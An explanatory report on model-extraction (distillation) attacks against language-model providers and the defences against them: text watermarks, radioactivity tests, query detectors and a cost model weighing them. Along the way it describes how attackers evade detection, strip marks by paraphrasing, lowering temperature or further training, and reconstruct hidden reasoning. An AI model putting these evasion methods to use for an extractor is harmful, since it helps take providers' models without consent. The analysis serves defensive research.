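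Adding *δ* multiplies a green word's odds by e^*δ*. If green and red words are equally likely at some point in a sentence, *δ* = 1 raises the chance of a green word from 50% to 73%. In a text of 200 such choices, someone with the key would expect to find about 146 green words instead of 100, but other readers would see nothing odd.

This method makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. Other methods leave the probabilities alone and change only how the model draws a word at random. In GumbelMax, for example, the key and the preceding words determine a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The model picks the word with the highest value of *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is its probability:

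| Candidate | *p* | *u* | *u*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| "big" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

Here the model writes "big". Other preceding words give different numbers, and over many such choices the model writes "big" 40% of the time, as it should.

A surrogate can learn from a mark that leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they are unchanged only on average over all possible keys, and the operator uses one key. Whenever the same preceding words recur, that key favours the same candidate. A surrogate trained on enough answers learns some of these preferences.

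Claude's text now carries a mark of this second kind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's rules on labelling AI-generated content, and any use against extraction would be a by-product.

Some methods put the mark elsewhere. GINSEW, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes briefly, adds a secret wave-shaped signal to the process that picks words. An operator could also choose marked words that are common in prompts on the subject it most wants to protect, so that distillation queries would activate the mark by themselves. *Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in how the model interacts with users instead of in its choice of words. In experiments, 63 surrogates from three model families reproduced this behaviour with a relative fidelity of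 89%, 81% and 45%. If users can notice the behaviour, an attacker can notice it more easily too.

### Finding the trace in a copy

In 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that models trained on marked text retain a faint version of the mark, and called such models radioactive. Xu and colleagues test for this by giving the suspect model *n* pieces of text, each with a different ending, and letting it choose the next word. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a model that has nothing to do with the key should choose green words about half the time. If the actual share *g* is higher, then the probability that an unrelated model would do as well is at most

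*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − ½)²).

With 1,000 pieces of text and 55% green words, *p* is 0.7%. With only 51% green words, *p* is 14% for 10,000 pieces, which proves nothing, but two in a billion for 100,000. The operator can therefore find a very weak trace if it can ask enough questions.

This calculation is safer than DAWN's because it doesn't depend on guesses about how innocent models behave. The green words were picked at random using the key, so an innocent model could favor them only by luck.

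The preference is tied to particular preceding words, however, and the surrogate can learn it only where the same words recur in its training data. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found that this makes the existing test fragile. They trained 1,200 surrogates of 24 kinds on marked solutions to mathematics problems, and developed a new test that needs only the suspect's answers:

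1. The operator asks the suspect 1,900 questions on the subject it may have copied.
2. The operator has the victim answer 512 other questions on that subject, first with the real key and then with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, it calculates how the weights of a small, neutral model would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives a direction of change for the suspect and one for each key.
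4. It removes the components that are common to the answers of unmarked models, which mostly reflect the subject and the format.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions agree with the suspect's. An unrelated model would put the real key first only once in 1,000 tests.

| Preceding words that determine the mark | Copies detected by the new test | By the older test |
|---|---|---|
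| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Both tests had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The new one is clearly better, and the surrogates it missed were mainly those that had failed to learn the mathematics, so their owners gained little from copying. But 0.1% is still far higher than DAWN's 2⁻⁶⁴. To reach one in a million, the operator would need about a million decoy keys and a set of answers for each.

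The operator also has to guess what kind of questions the attacker used. Chang and colleagues tested 100 surrogates on five kinds of question, with a mark determined by the three preceding words and a false-positive rate of 1%. The new test detected 83% of the surrogates with questions from the collection the attacker had used, and 38% with questions from another collection of competition mathematics. The rate fell to 10% with school mathematics, 4% with programming and 1% with ordinary conversation. A negative result on one subject is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker didn't copy the model's answers on another.

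Most of the training data must also carry the mark. The new test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the answers were marked, and it exceeded 90% only when three quarters were. An attacker who combined answers from several companies could easily end up below that share without trying to hide anything.

### What marking does to the answers

How much a watermark lowers text quality depends on how hard it pushes the model towards particular words. The green-list method favours all green words equally, even those that hardly fit. Xu and colleagues therefore use a smaller proxy model to predict which words a surrogate would learn easily. If *q* is the proxy's probability for a word and *L* is the total probability of all green words, they change the word's score in proportion to *q*(1 − *L*) if it is green and −*qL* if it is red.

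| Candidate | *q* | List | Green-list method | Targeted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 0.6 | green | + *δ* | + 0.18*λ* |
| "so" | 0.3 | red | 0 | − 0.21*λ* |
| "hence" | 0.1 | green | + *δ* | + 0.03*λ* |

Here *λ* sets the strength of the watermark. The targeted method boosts "therefore" six times as much as "hence", while the green-list method boosts them equally. The result is a watermark in the usual sense because it alters the answers, though Xu and colleagues call it a fingerprint.

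On school mathematics, the targeted method lowered *p* from 0.09 to 0.01 when answers were equally accurate, but one in a hundred models that were not copies might still look as suspicious. Stronger marks made the victim less accurate. In one experiment, it solved 52% of the problems with the targeted mark and 47% with a green-list mark. Few customers would pay for a model that inaccurate, and Xu and colleagues expect companies to use such marks only on requests they suspect.

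Watermarks that change only the random draw preserve quality much better. Anthropic saw no effect on Claude's text in internal tests. Google DeepMind had earlier used SynthID-Text on some of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For models that reason at length, *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports 71.34% accuracy on a mathematics competition with its own watermark and 71.52% without one. Several other watermarks reduced accuracy noticeably.

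A good watermark does not make stolen answers less useful to the attacker. *TextSeal* (2026) compared surrogates trained on a victim's unmarked reasoning with surrogates trained on reasoning that carried one of three marks, including SynthID. All three marks passed into the copies, which improved at mathematics about as much as the copy trained on unmarked reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) even requires that the mark not reduce the surrogate's accuracy. That is sensible if the aim is to identify copies, because an attacker whose surrogate turned out badly might look for the reason.

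A watermark that never makes the model choose a worse word can add little signal where only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the model has to write "4". Code generally carries less of the watermark than other text for the same reason, and coding was one of the main abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax sought from Claude. The watermark may therefore be weakest in some of the answers that extractors want most.

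### Removing the mark

*Asking Back* reports recent work showing that an attacker who paraphrases the marked answers before training on them can strip marks based on word choice and still transfer the knowledge. This makes sense because the mark depends on the exact words and their order, which can change without losing most of the knowledge. Paraphrasing millions of answers takes another model and some computing power, but an attacker who can afford to collect that many answers can probably afford this too.

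Attackers may weaken the mark without knowing it exists. Customers of many models can set the temperature, which determines how strongly the model prefers the most likely words. At a low temperature, the model has fewer open choices that can carry the mark. When Chang and colleagues halved the temperature, the older test's detection rate fell from 43% to 7% for marks determined by one preceding word, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The new test still detected every copy. For marks determined by three preceding words, however, the new test's detection rate fell from 99% to 51%. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

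Further training of the finished surrogate is a greater problem, because developers do it anyway. Chang and colleagues continued to train copies that the new test had detected every time. These are the results for a mark determined by one preceding word, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Further training on unmarked data | Change in mathematics score | New test | Older test | Test with access to the weights |
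|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of general reasoning | +4.8 points | 1% | 15% | 82% |
| Mathematics in several languages | +7.0 points | 16% | 34% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | +2.4 points | 100% | 42% | 100% |

Training on general reasoning hid the mark from the new test almost completely and made the copy better at mathematics, so the attacker gave up nothing. After either kind of training on worked examples, the older test did better than the new one. An operator would therefore be wise to run both and adjust for the extra chance of a false match from running two tests.

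The mark was still in the weights, as the last column shows. Chang and colleagues found it there by using the answers that the attacker had trained the surrogate on. An operator would have those answers only if it had stored what it sent to the attacker's accounts. When the attacker reworded the answers before training, the mark was again hard to find in the surrogate's text but detectable in its weights.

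Compressing a surrogate was less effective at removing the watermark. Storing its weights with lower precision or setting a tenth of them to zero hardly affected detection. Harsher compression weakened the mark but also made the model much worse. Chang and colleagues explain this by the direction in which each operation moves the weights. A small shift in one particular direction removes the mark, but an attacker without the key doesn't know that direction.

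### From a match to a proof

An attacker who keeps the surrogate private escapes all these tests. One who sells access can still interfere, because the attacker controls the interface that receives the test queries. DAWN's judge sends images from the attacker's own training data, so the attacker could look up each incoming image and answer the familiar ones differently. Szyller and colleagues suggest that the judge add noise to the images, so that the attacker has to search for near matches. On their system, searching 100,000 photographs took more than seven seconds per query, which is too slow for a commercial service, though better search methods would shorten that. The language-model tests use new questions, which the attacker cannot look up.

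#### False claims of ownership

The accuser may also be dishonest. A company that wants to discredit a competitor's independently built classifier can query its own model and the competitor's, and collect images on which they disagree. It can then present the competitor's answers as errors it planted, all of which the competitor's model will reproduce.

DAWN's public list is meant to prevent this. Each record must carry a later date than the victim model, and if both sides claim to have the original, the model with the earlier date wins. These rules seem to leave a gap, because if the dishonest company registered its model first, it could wait for the competitor's release, collect the disagreements and register them as the record of an invented customer. That record would pass the judge's check that the accuser's model gives different labels. A safer procedure would require the company to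 register its records before the suspect model appears, and have the judge recalculate the errors from a key the company had also registered. Even then, an accuser might register images it had altered to mislead many independent models in the same way.

An accuser can play a similar trick with the keys of language-model watermarks. In Chang and colleagues' test, an innocent model has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a given key. An accuser who tries 1,000 keys can therefore expect to find one that matches, and could then claim to have used that key all along. The stated error rate holds only if the operator committed to a key beforehand, for example by publishing the key's hash before the suspect model came out.

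#### Marks inherited from public text

An accuser who finds a genuine watermark match can still be wrong about how the mark got into the other model. Claude's mark stays in the text when someone copies it, and Anthropic applies it worldwide, in its own products and through cloud partners. People post Claude's answers on websites and in public code, which other developers collect as training data. A company could therefore train a model on a large amount of marked text without sending Claude a query. SenseTime is an intermediate case because it knowingly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, but the answers were obtained through other people's accounts.

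The tests do not rule this out. A low *p* makes it unlikely that the suspect model is independent of the key, but a model trained on public Claude text is not independent of it. Decoy keys don't help, because nobody has published text marked with them.

If current tests detect little when 10% of the training answers are marked, a model that picked up a small share of Claude's text from the web should usually pass them. That threshold comes from small sets of worked solutions, though, and may not hold for training on billions of web pages. A more sensitive test would catch more extractors who had diluted or reworded their data, but it would also find the mark in more models that had only picked it up from the web.

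The mark in Claude's text cannot by itself show whether a suspect model inherited it innocently, because, according to Anthropic, nobody can trace the mark to a person, organisation or conversation. DAWN's records do identify an account, which makes innocent inheritance much easier to rule out. An operator with a mark like Claude's would have to show that the trace in the suspect model was much stronger than in other recent models trained on the same kind of public text.

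## Would reliable detection make watermarks unnecessary?

Suppose an operator had a detector it could trust. The case for then dropping watermarks rests on five premises:

1. Operators watermark answers only because of extraction.
2. The detector notices nearly every extraction.
3. It does so before the attacker has enough answers to train a useful surrogate.
4. It covers every route by which answers reach other people's training data.
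5. The operator can act on an alarm without further proof.

If all five conditions hold, there are almost no surrogates left for a watermark to expose. The conditions may nearly hold for a company that sells a retina-scan classifier to forty hospitals under contract, since it knows every customer and can end any contract. They are much harder to meet for a language model with millions of customers.

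### Watermarks with another purpose

Claude has a watermark because of the EU's labelling rules, not because of extraction, so even a perfect extraction detector would leave the duty to label in place. Anthropic reports that around 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the law requires a mark in the text but doesn't require anyone to test competitors' models for it. But an operator that has to mark its text anyway pays extra only for the tests, which makes watermarks cheaper as a defence. The largest expense in Chang and colleagues' test is having the victim model produce about half a million answers under 1,000 different keys. The operator pays for this only once, because it can reuse the answers for every suspect model.

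Watermarks also have drawbacks for users, or users believe they do. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, finds it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity to hide clues in the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could stamp its own release with an AI signature by having Claude tidy it up. Anthropic answers that lightly proofread text contains too few of Claude's own words for the mark to be detected, although a translation carries the mark throughout. It also cites a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. If the law requires the mark, dropping the extraction test would not remove it, so these objections would remain.

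### Missed, late and indirect extraction

The evidence gives the least support to the premise that a detector notices nearly every extraction. Attackers who send realistic queries can look like customers, and for some models a proof rules out any efficient detector that uses only the queries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the steps of a proof, which could come from a mathematician or from someone training a model to prove theorems.

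Payment records and timing can expose attackers whose questions look ordinary, but they reveal little about a firm that opens one account in its own name. A watermark is probably most useful against such a firm, because the firm can be taken to court and may never think to reword the answers.

Detection may also come too late. Javaheri and colleagues judge from the public reports that operators can probably recognise groups of related queries only in hindsight. Even noticing a campaign may not end it, since Alibaba seems to have collected most of its data after Anthropic noticed what it was doing. Operators have since become faster, and Anthropic now bans some accounts within hours.

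However, attackers may need less than operators assume. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak public model write out plausible full reasoning from the final answers and reasoning summaries that Claude, GPT and Gemini show customers. They trained a small Llama model on the result and then improved it with reinforcement learning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, the Llama model ended up about as good at mathematics as one trained on the real hidden reasoning, which the researchers had extracted for comparison. They couldn't make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the extraction method.

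The surrogates in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. If it does, cutting the theft of hidden reasoning by 90% or more reduces what attackers can learn by much less, and a detector tuned to requests for hidden reasoning would miss people who collect only the output every customer sees.

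Query detectors can't catch someone who buys a model's answers from other users instead of querying the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but describes buying other people's conversations as an elusive route. The operator can pursue resellers, but it never sees the buyer. A watermark has an advantage here because it stays in the text however often the text is resold, and a buyer who doesn't know about it has no reason to remove it.

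Text watermarks also miss some extraction, though. Several laboratories used Claude to grade their models' work, and a grade of 7 out of 10 has no wording to mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) tries to solve this by putting the mark into the scores. A model trained on the scores picks up a recognisable habit in the form of its answers and in how it solves problems, even though it has never seen the victim model's answers. The habit remains detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts at removal weaken it.

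### Suspicion and proof

An alarm about an account's traffic is usually enough for an operator to close the account, but it doesn't show that a competitor's finished model is a copy. The competitor may have discarded the answers or used them for something else. A watermark test examines the model itself, which outsiders can also query, whereas only the operator can see its account records.

Outsiders would still need the key to check for a watermark. Stellman (2026) writes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark and that laboratories tightly control their keys and detectors. Secrecy helps protect the mark, because anyone with a detector could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. But it also means that the public must trust the accuser about a watermark match, just as it must with an account record, unless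 a neutral examiner holds the key and repeats the test.

Detection lets an operator cut attackers off, but the operator still needs proof if they can come back. Alibaba moved to other accounts after it was banned, so the ban only delayed the extraction.

### Could good watermarks replace detection?

Reliable watermarks could also make detection unnecessary. If every copy carried a mark that proved its origin, extraction would be a bad investment, and the operator could stop monitoring. Honest customers would then face no false alarms or identity checks, and the operator would not have to store their queries.

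Proof deters an attacker only if it leads to something the attacker fears. A firm in the operator's own country might face a lawsuit and lose its customers. If a US court rules against a laboratory in China, the laboratory can probably ignore the ruling at home, and Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Proof might still persuade foreign customers or cloud companies to avoid the model, or a government to restrict its developer, but these are political decisions that the operator can't count on.

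A watermark also proves copying too late to prevent some of the harm, whereas detection at least limits how much the attacker gets. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that foreign laboratories could pass the copied abilities on to military and surveillance systems. Nobody can test such a system for a mark if it never appears in public. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them, and a successful test won't remove those copies.

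Watermark tests also work better when the operator has already detected the extraction. Chang and colleagues' test seldom succeeds unless the operator asks about the subject the attacker copied, which the operator can learn from the attacker's logged queries. Their most robust test needs the suspect's weights and the answers the attacker trained on. An operator that stopped monitoring and kept no records would have neither the queries nor the answers. Good watermarks could therefore replace detection only against attackers who release their models and have something to lose from exposure.

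### Six attacks and ten defences

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests detectors and watermarks against the same attacks, which include SeqKD, QEDKS, Model Leeching, LoRD, SODA and GAD. SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD take their questions from the same fixed pool, and Model Leeching wraps questions from that pool in templates. LoRD, SODA and GAD also compare the victim's answers with the surrogate's own attempts. LoRD ranks pairs of attempts, SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answer to its own, and GAD trains a second model to distinguish the victim's answers from the surrogate's.

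| Attack, with 1,000 queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Similarity to victim | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12% |
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56% |

The elaborate training methods brought no clear benefit. An attacker can therefore use the simplest method, whose queries were among the hardest to detect.

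#### The query detectors

Liu and colleagues tested three query detectors on windows of 50 queries:

| Detector | Windows from the fixed pool flagged | Windows of generated questions flagged | Legitimate windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

The first column matters most because four of the six attacks send questions from that pool unchanged. Even with so few windows, the difference between 0 and 20 is far too large to be chance. Windows of 50 queries are very small for the MMD detector, but larger ones can't help if the attacker asks the same questions as customers.

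#### Altered answers

The defences antidistillation sampling, DOGe and Trace Rewriting altered the answers to make them worse training material. Liu and colleagues tried each against SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA. Across these nine combinations, the surrogate's accuracy changed by −3.5 to +0.6 percentage points, and only one loss exceeded 1.1 points.

Even that loss might not last. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small surrogate on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, at strengths that reduced the victim's own performance by 10% or 30%. The surrogate was clearly worse at first than one trained on unaltered answers, but it almost caught up after reinforcement learning. The benchmark measured surrogates straight after distillation, so it may overstate how well this kind of defence works.

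#### The watermarks

The benchmark included GINSEW, the targeted word preferences of Xu and colleagues, and a green-list watermark called Radioactivity. For the last two, the table gives *p*, the probability that an unrelated model would look at least as suspicious. If a watermark works, *p* should be tiny in the last column but not unusually small in the column before it.

| Mark | Attack | *p* after training on unmarked answers | *p* after training on marked answers |
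|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | SeqKD | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted | QEDKS | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Targeted | SODA | 1 | 1 |
| Radioactivity | SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Radioactivity | QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| Radioactivity | SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 |

No row shows a watermark that reached the copy. For GINSEW, the signal-to-noise ratio was effectively zero (below 3 × 10⁻²⁰) in every case, marked or not.

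The Radioactivity test for QEDKS gave a *p* of about one in 40 million for a surrogate that had never seen a marked answer. This false positive is worse than a failure to detect, since an operator who tested only the other surrogate would have claimed overwhelming proof. Repetition may be the cause, because a test that counts each repeat of a phrase as new evidence will overstate its result. Chang and colleagues count each combination of words only once when they run the same kind of test. Whatever the cause, no operator should rely on a calculated *p* without first running the test on models it knows to be innocent.

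These results are weaker evidence about watermarks in general than they seem. Training updated the SeqKD surrogate's weights at most 32 times, and a model that has hardly learned from the answers can't have learned much of the mark. QEDKS trained its surrogate harder, so light training can't be the whole explanation. But Liu and colleagues trained all their surrogates through a small add-on to the weights, with a size, or rank, of 16. Chang and colleagues' new test found only 16% of copies at that rank, but all of them at rank 512. The Radioactivity mark also depended on four words of context, and Chang and colleagues found the older test already nearly useless with three.

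More training data can make up for a small add-on. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) studies a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many sub-networks. Its simulated attacker had the victim continue 40,000 passages of web text, then trained a Llama model on about 20 million tokens of the output, again at rank 16. By comparison, a thousand answers in the benchmark contain at most 1.5 million tokens. The test flagged 79% to 81% of the surrogate's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from surrogates trained on an unmarked victim's output.

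#### Rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues also let the attacker reword the marked answers before training. One method was DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing. The other translated each answer into French and back. The figures are for the Radioactivity mark and the SeqKD attack, in a separate set of runs:

| Answers used for training | *p* | Surrogate's accuracy | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
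| Unmarked | 0.90 | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Marked | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated twice | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Rewriting moved the signal back towards that of an unmarked copy, but even the original 0.31 would have been too weak to convince anyone. The more useful finding is that translation lowered the attacker's accuracy by over nine points, while paraphrasing lowered it by two. An attacker who wants the victim's abilities won't mind the lower similarity, which may even help to hide the copy's origin.

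An attacker may be able to remove a watermark with a better paraphraser without making the answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* tested paraphrasing as a defence, in which the operator rewords its own answers to make them worse training data. The defence did poorly in mathematics, where the surrogate scored 69.4% with paraphrasing at full strength, compared with 67.8% after training on the original wording.

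#### What the benchmark leaves open

The tenth defence, the fingerprinting method DuFFin, did worse than guessing. When Liu and colleagues paired each of three surrogates with each of four models that were not copies, the surrogate scored higher in only 2 of the 12 pairs.

The benchmark tested all ten defences against attackers with only 1,000 queries, and the victims were open-weight Llama and Qwen models rather than a commercial service. It also ran four attacks with up to 10,000 queries, but the extra data often made the copy worse. The SeqKD copy's similarity to the victim fell from 0.337 to 0.139, and nearly half the four-word sequences in its output were repeats, which suggests a problem with the training. Known campaigns have collected between 150,000 and 151 million exchanges. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether watermarks survive in a copy trained at full scale,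 though it is good evidence that detectors miss natural questions.

### When a watermark is worth its cost

A simple model helps to show how good detection would have to be before an operator could drop its watermark. It is an illustration, and the amounts of money are invented. Let *d* be the share of extractions that the operator stops in time, *m* the chance that the mark later proves copying in a case the operator missed, *W* what it would be worth to prove every extraction attempted in a year, and *C* the yearly cost of marking and testing. The watermark then adds

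*V* = (1 − *d*) × *m* × *W* − *C*,

which is zero when *d* = 1 − *C*/(*mW*). Above that break-even rate, the watermark costs more than it brings in.

Suppose that *W* is $100 million, *C* is $2 million and *m* is 0.4. The break-even detection rate is then 1 − 2/40, or 95%. This value of *m* is slightly below the 45% of copies that Chang and colleagues detected with a mark based on three preceding words, but it is still generous, because their test was given the subject and their attackers did not reword anything.

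This calculation assumes that the attackers who escape detection are no better than others at removing marks. They may well be better, since both take skill and money. Suppose that three quarters of attackers are careless, and the mark would expose half of them, while the other quarter are careful, and it would expose only a tenth. The average is still 0.4. But if the detector catches all the careless attackers before it catches any careful one, the watermark is worth much less:

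| Extractions stopped in time | Watermark's added value if escape and removal are unrelated | Added value if careful attackers escape both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $38 million | $38 million |
| 50% | $18 million | $13 million |
| 80% | $6 million | $0 |
| 90% | $2 million | −$1 million |
| 95% | $0 | −$1.5 million |
| 99% | −$1.6 million | −$1.9 million |

The break-even rate falls from 95% to 80% because the watermark is now nearly useless against people who evade the detector. An operator in this position would be right to drop the watermark but would still be vulnerable to extraction, since the detector is no better than before.

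The attack by Javaheri and colleagues could defeat both detection and watermarks. It collects only what ordinary customers see, and it trains the surrogate on reasoning newly written by another model, so most of the victim's word choices are absent from the training data.

Other attackers escape detection without any skill. A company that buys transcripts from a data vendor, or extracts a model through a single account in its own name, may train on the text unaltered. If most missed extractions came from such attackers and *m* were 0.8, the break-even rate would rise to 97.5%. Nobody has measured which kind of attacker is more common.

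The other quantities matter just as much:

- *Late alarms.* If the detector notices 95% of extractions but half of those alarms come too late, *d* is only 47.5%, and with the original figures the watermark adds $19 million.
- *A mark the law already requires.* If only the tests cost extra, say $200,000 a year, the break-even rate is 99.5%.
- *Attackers beyond the reach of courts.* If proof is worth only a fifth as much because most of the attackers can ignore it, the break-even rate is 75%.

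The model leaves out false accusations, which would lower the watermark's value, and deterrence, which would raise it. Reliable detection can make a watermark not worth having, but how reliable it must be depends on which attackers escape it and what the operator could do with proof of extraction.

### Marking only suspected accounts

An operator could also mark only the answers it sends to accounts it already suspects. Honest customers would mostly get unmarked text, so the operator could use a stronger mark, even one that made the answers slightly worse. It could also give each suspected group its own key. Finding a group's mark in a copy would then link the copy to answers sent to those accounts, which the mark in Claude's text cannot do. Marking an honest customer's answers by mistake would also do much less harm than closing the account, because the mark is only a faint preference for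 certain words.

The drawback is that the operator can only mark what it notices. Suppose, with the figures above, that an operator stops 80% of extractions in time, and that its selective marks cost $200,000 a year. How much they add depends on what happens to the remaining 20%:

| Suspected, but not stopped in time | Never suspected | Value of marking everyone | Value of marking suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
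| 15% | 5% | $6 million | $5.8 million |
| 5% | 15% | $6 million | $1.8 million |

Selective marking works nearly as well as universal marking when the detector catches extraction late, but far worse when the detector misses it entirely. The campaigns disclosed in 2026 can't show which failure is more common, because companies disclose only the campaigns they notice.

Starting late also weakens the mark, because Chang and colleagues' test became reliable only when about three quarters of the training answers were marked. To reach that share, an operator has to send the attacker about three marked answers for every unmarked one the attacker already has.

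Selective marking would have required Anthropic to let through another 86 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, after the 28.8 million it had first counted. At the campaign's later rate, this would have taken 39 days. Any new pool of accounts would also have received unmarked answers until Anthropic recognised it. Selective marking therefore makes sense while an operator is still unsure whether to close an account, but it is a poor reason to let a known extraction continue.

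### Detection and watermarks compared

*DistillGuard* treats query detection and watermarking as separate defences that an operator can combine. They fail in different places, though some attackers can defeat both:

| | Detection from queries and accounts | Watermark in every answer | Mark for suspected accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or during extraction, though often late | After someone releases the copy or sells access to it | Marking starts with the suspicion, proof comes after release |
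| Cost to the operator | Monitoring, stored records, analysts, lost custom | Little for marking, more for testing suspect models | Both monitoring and testing, but less marking |
| Effect on honest users | None for most, but blocked requests, identity checks or bans for a few | Slight or none with the best marks, but everyone gets them | None for most, possibly worse answers for wrongly suspected customers |
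| Evidence | Suspicious traffic, sometimes linked to an organisation | A statistical link between a finished model and the victim's text | A link between a finished model and particular accounts |
| Known failures | Natural questions, many unlinked accounts, resold transcripts | Rewording, further training, diluted data, private copies, copying from public text | Every extraction the detector misses, late starts, rewording, private copies |
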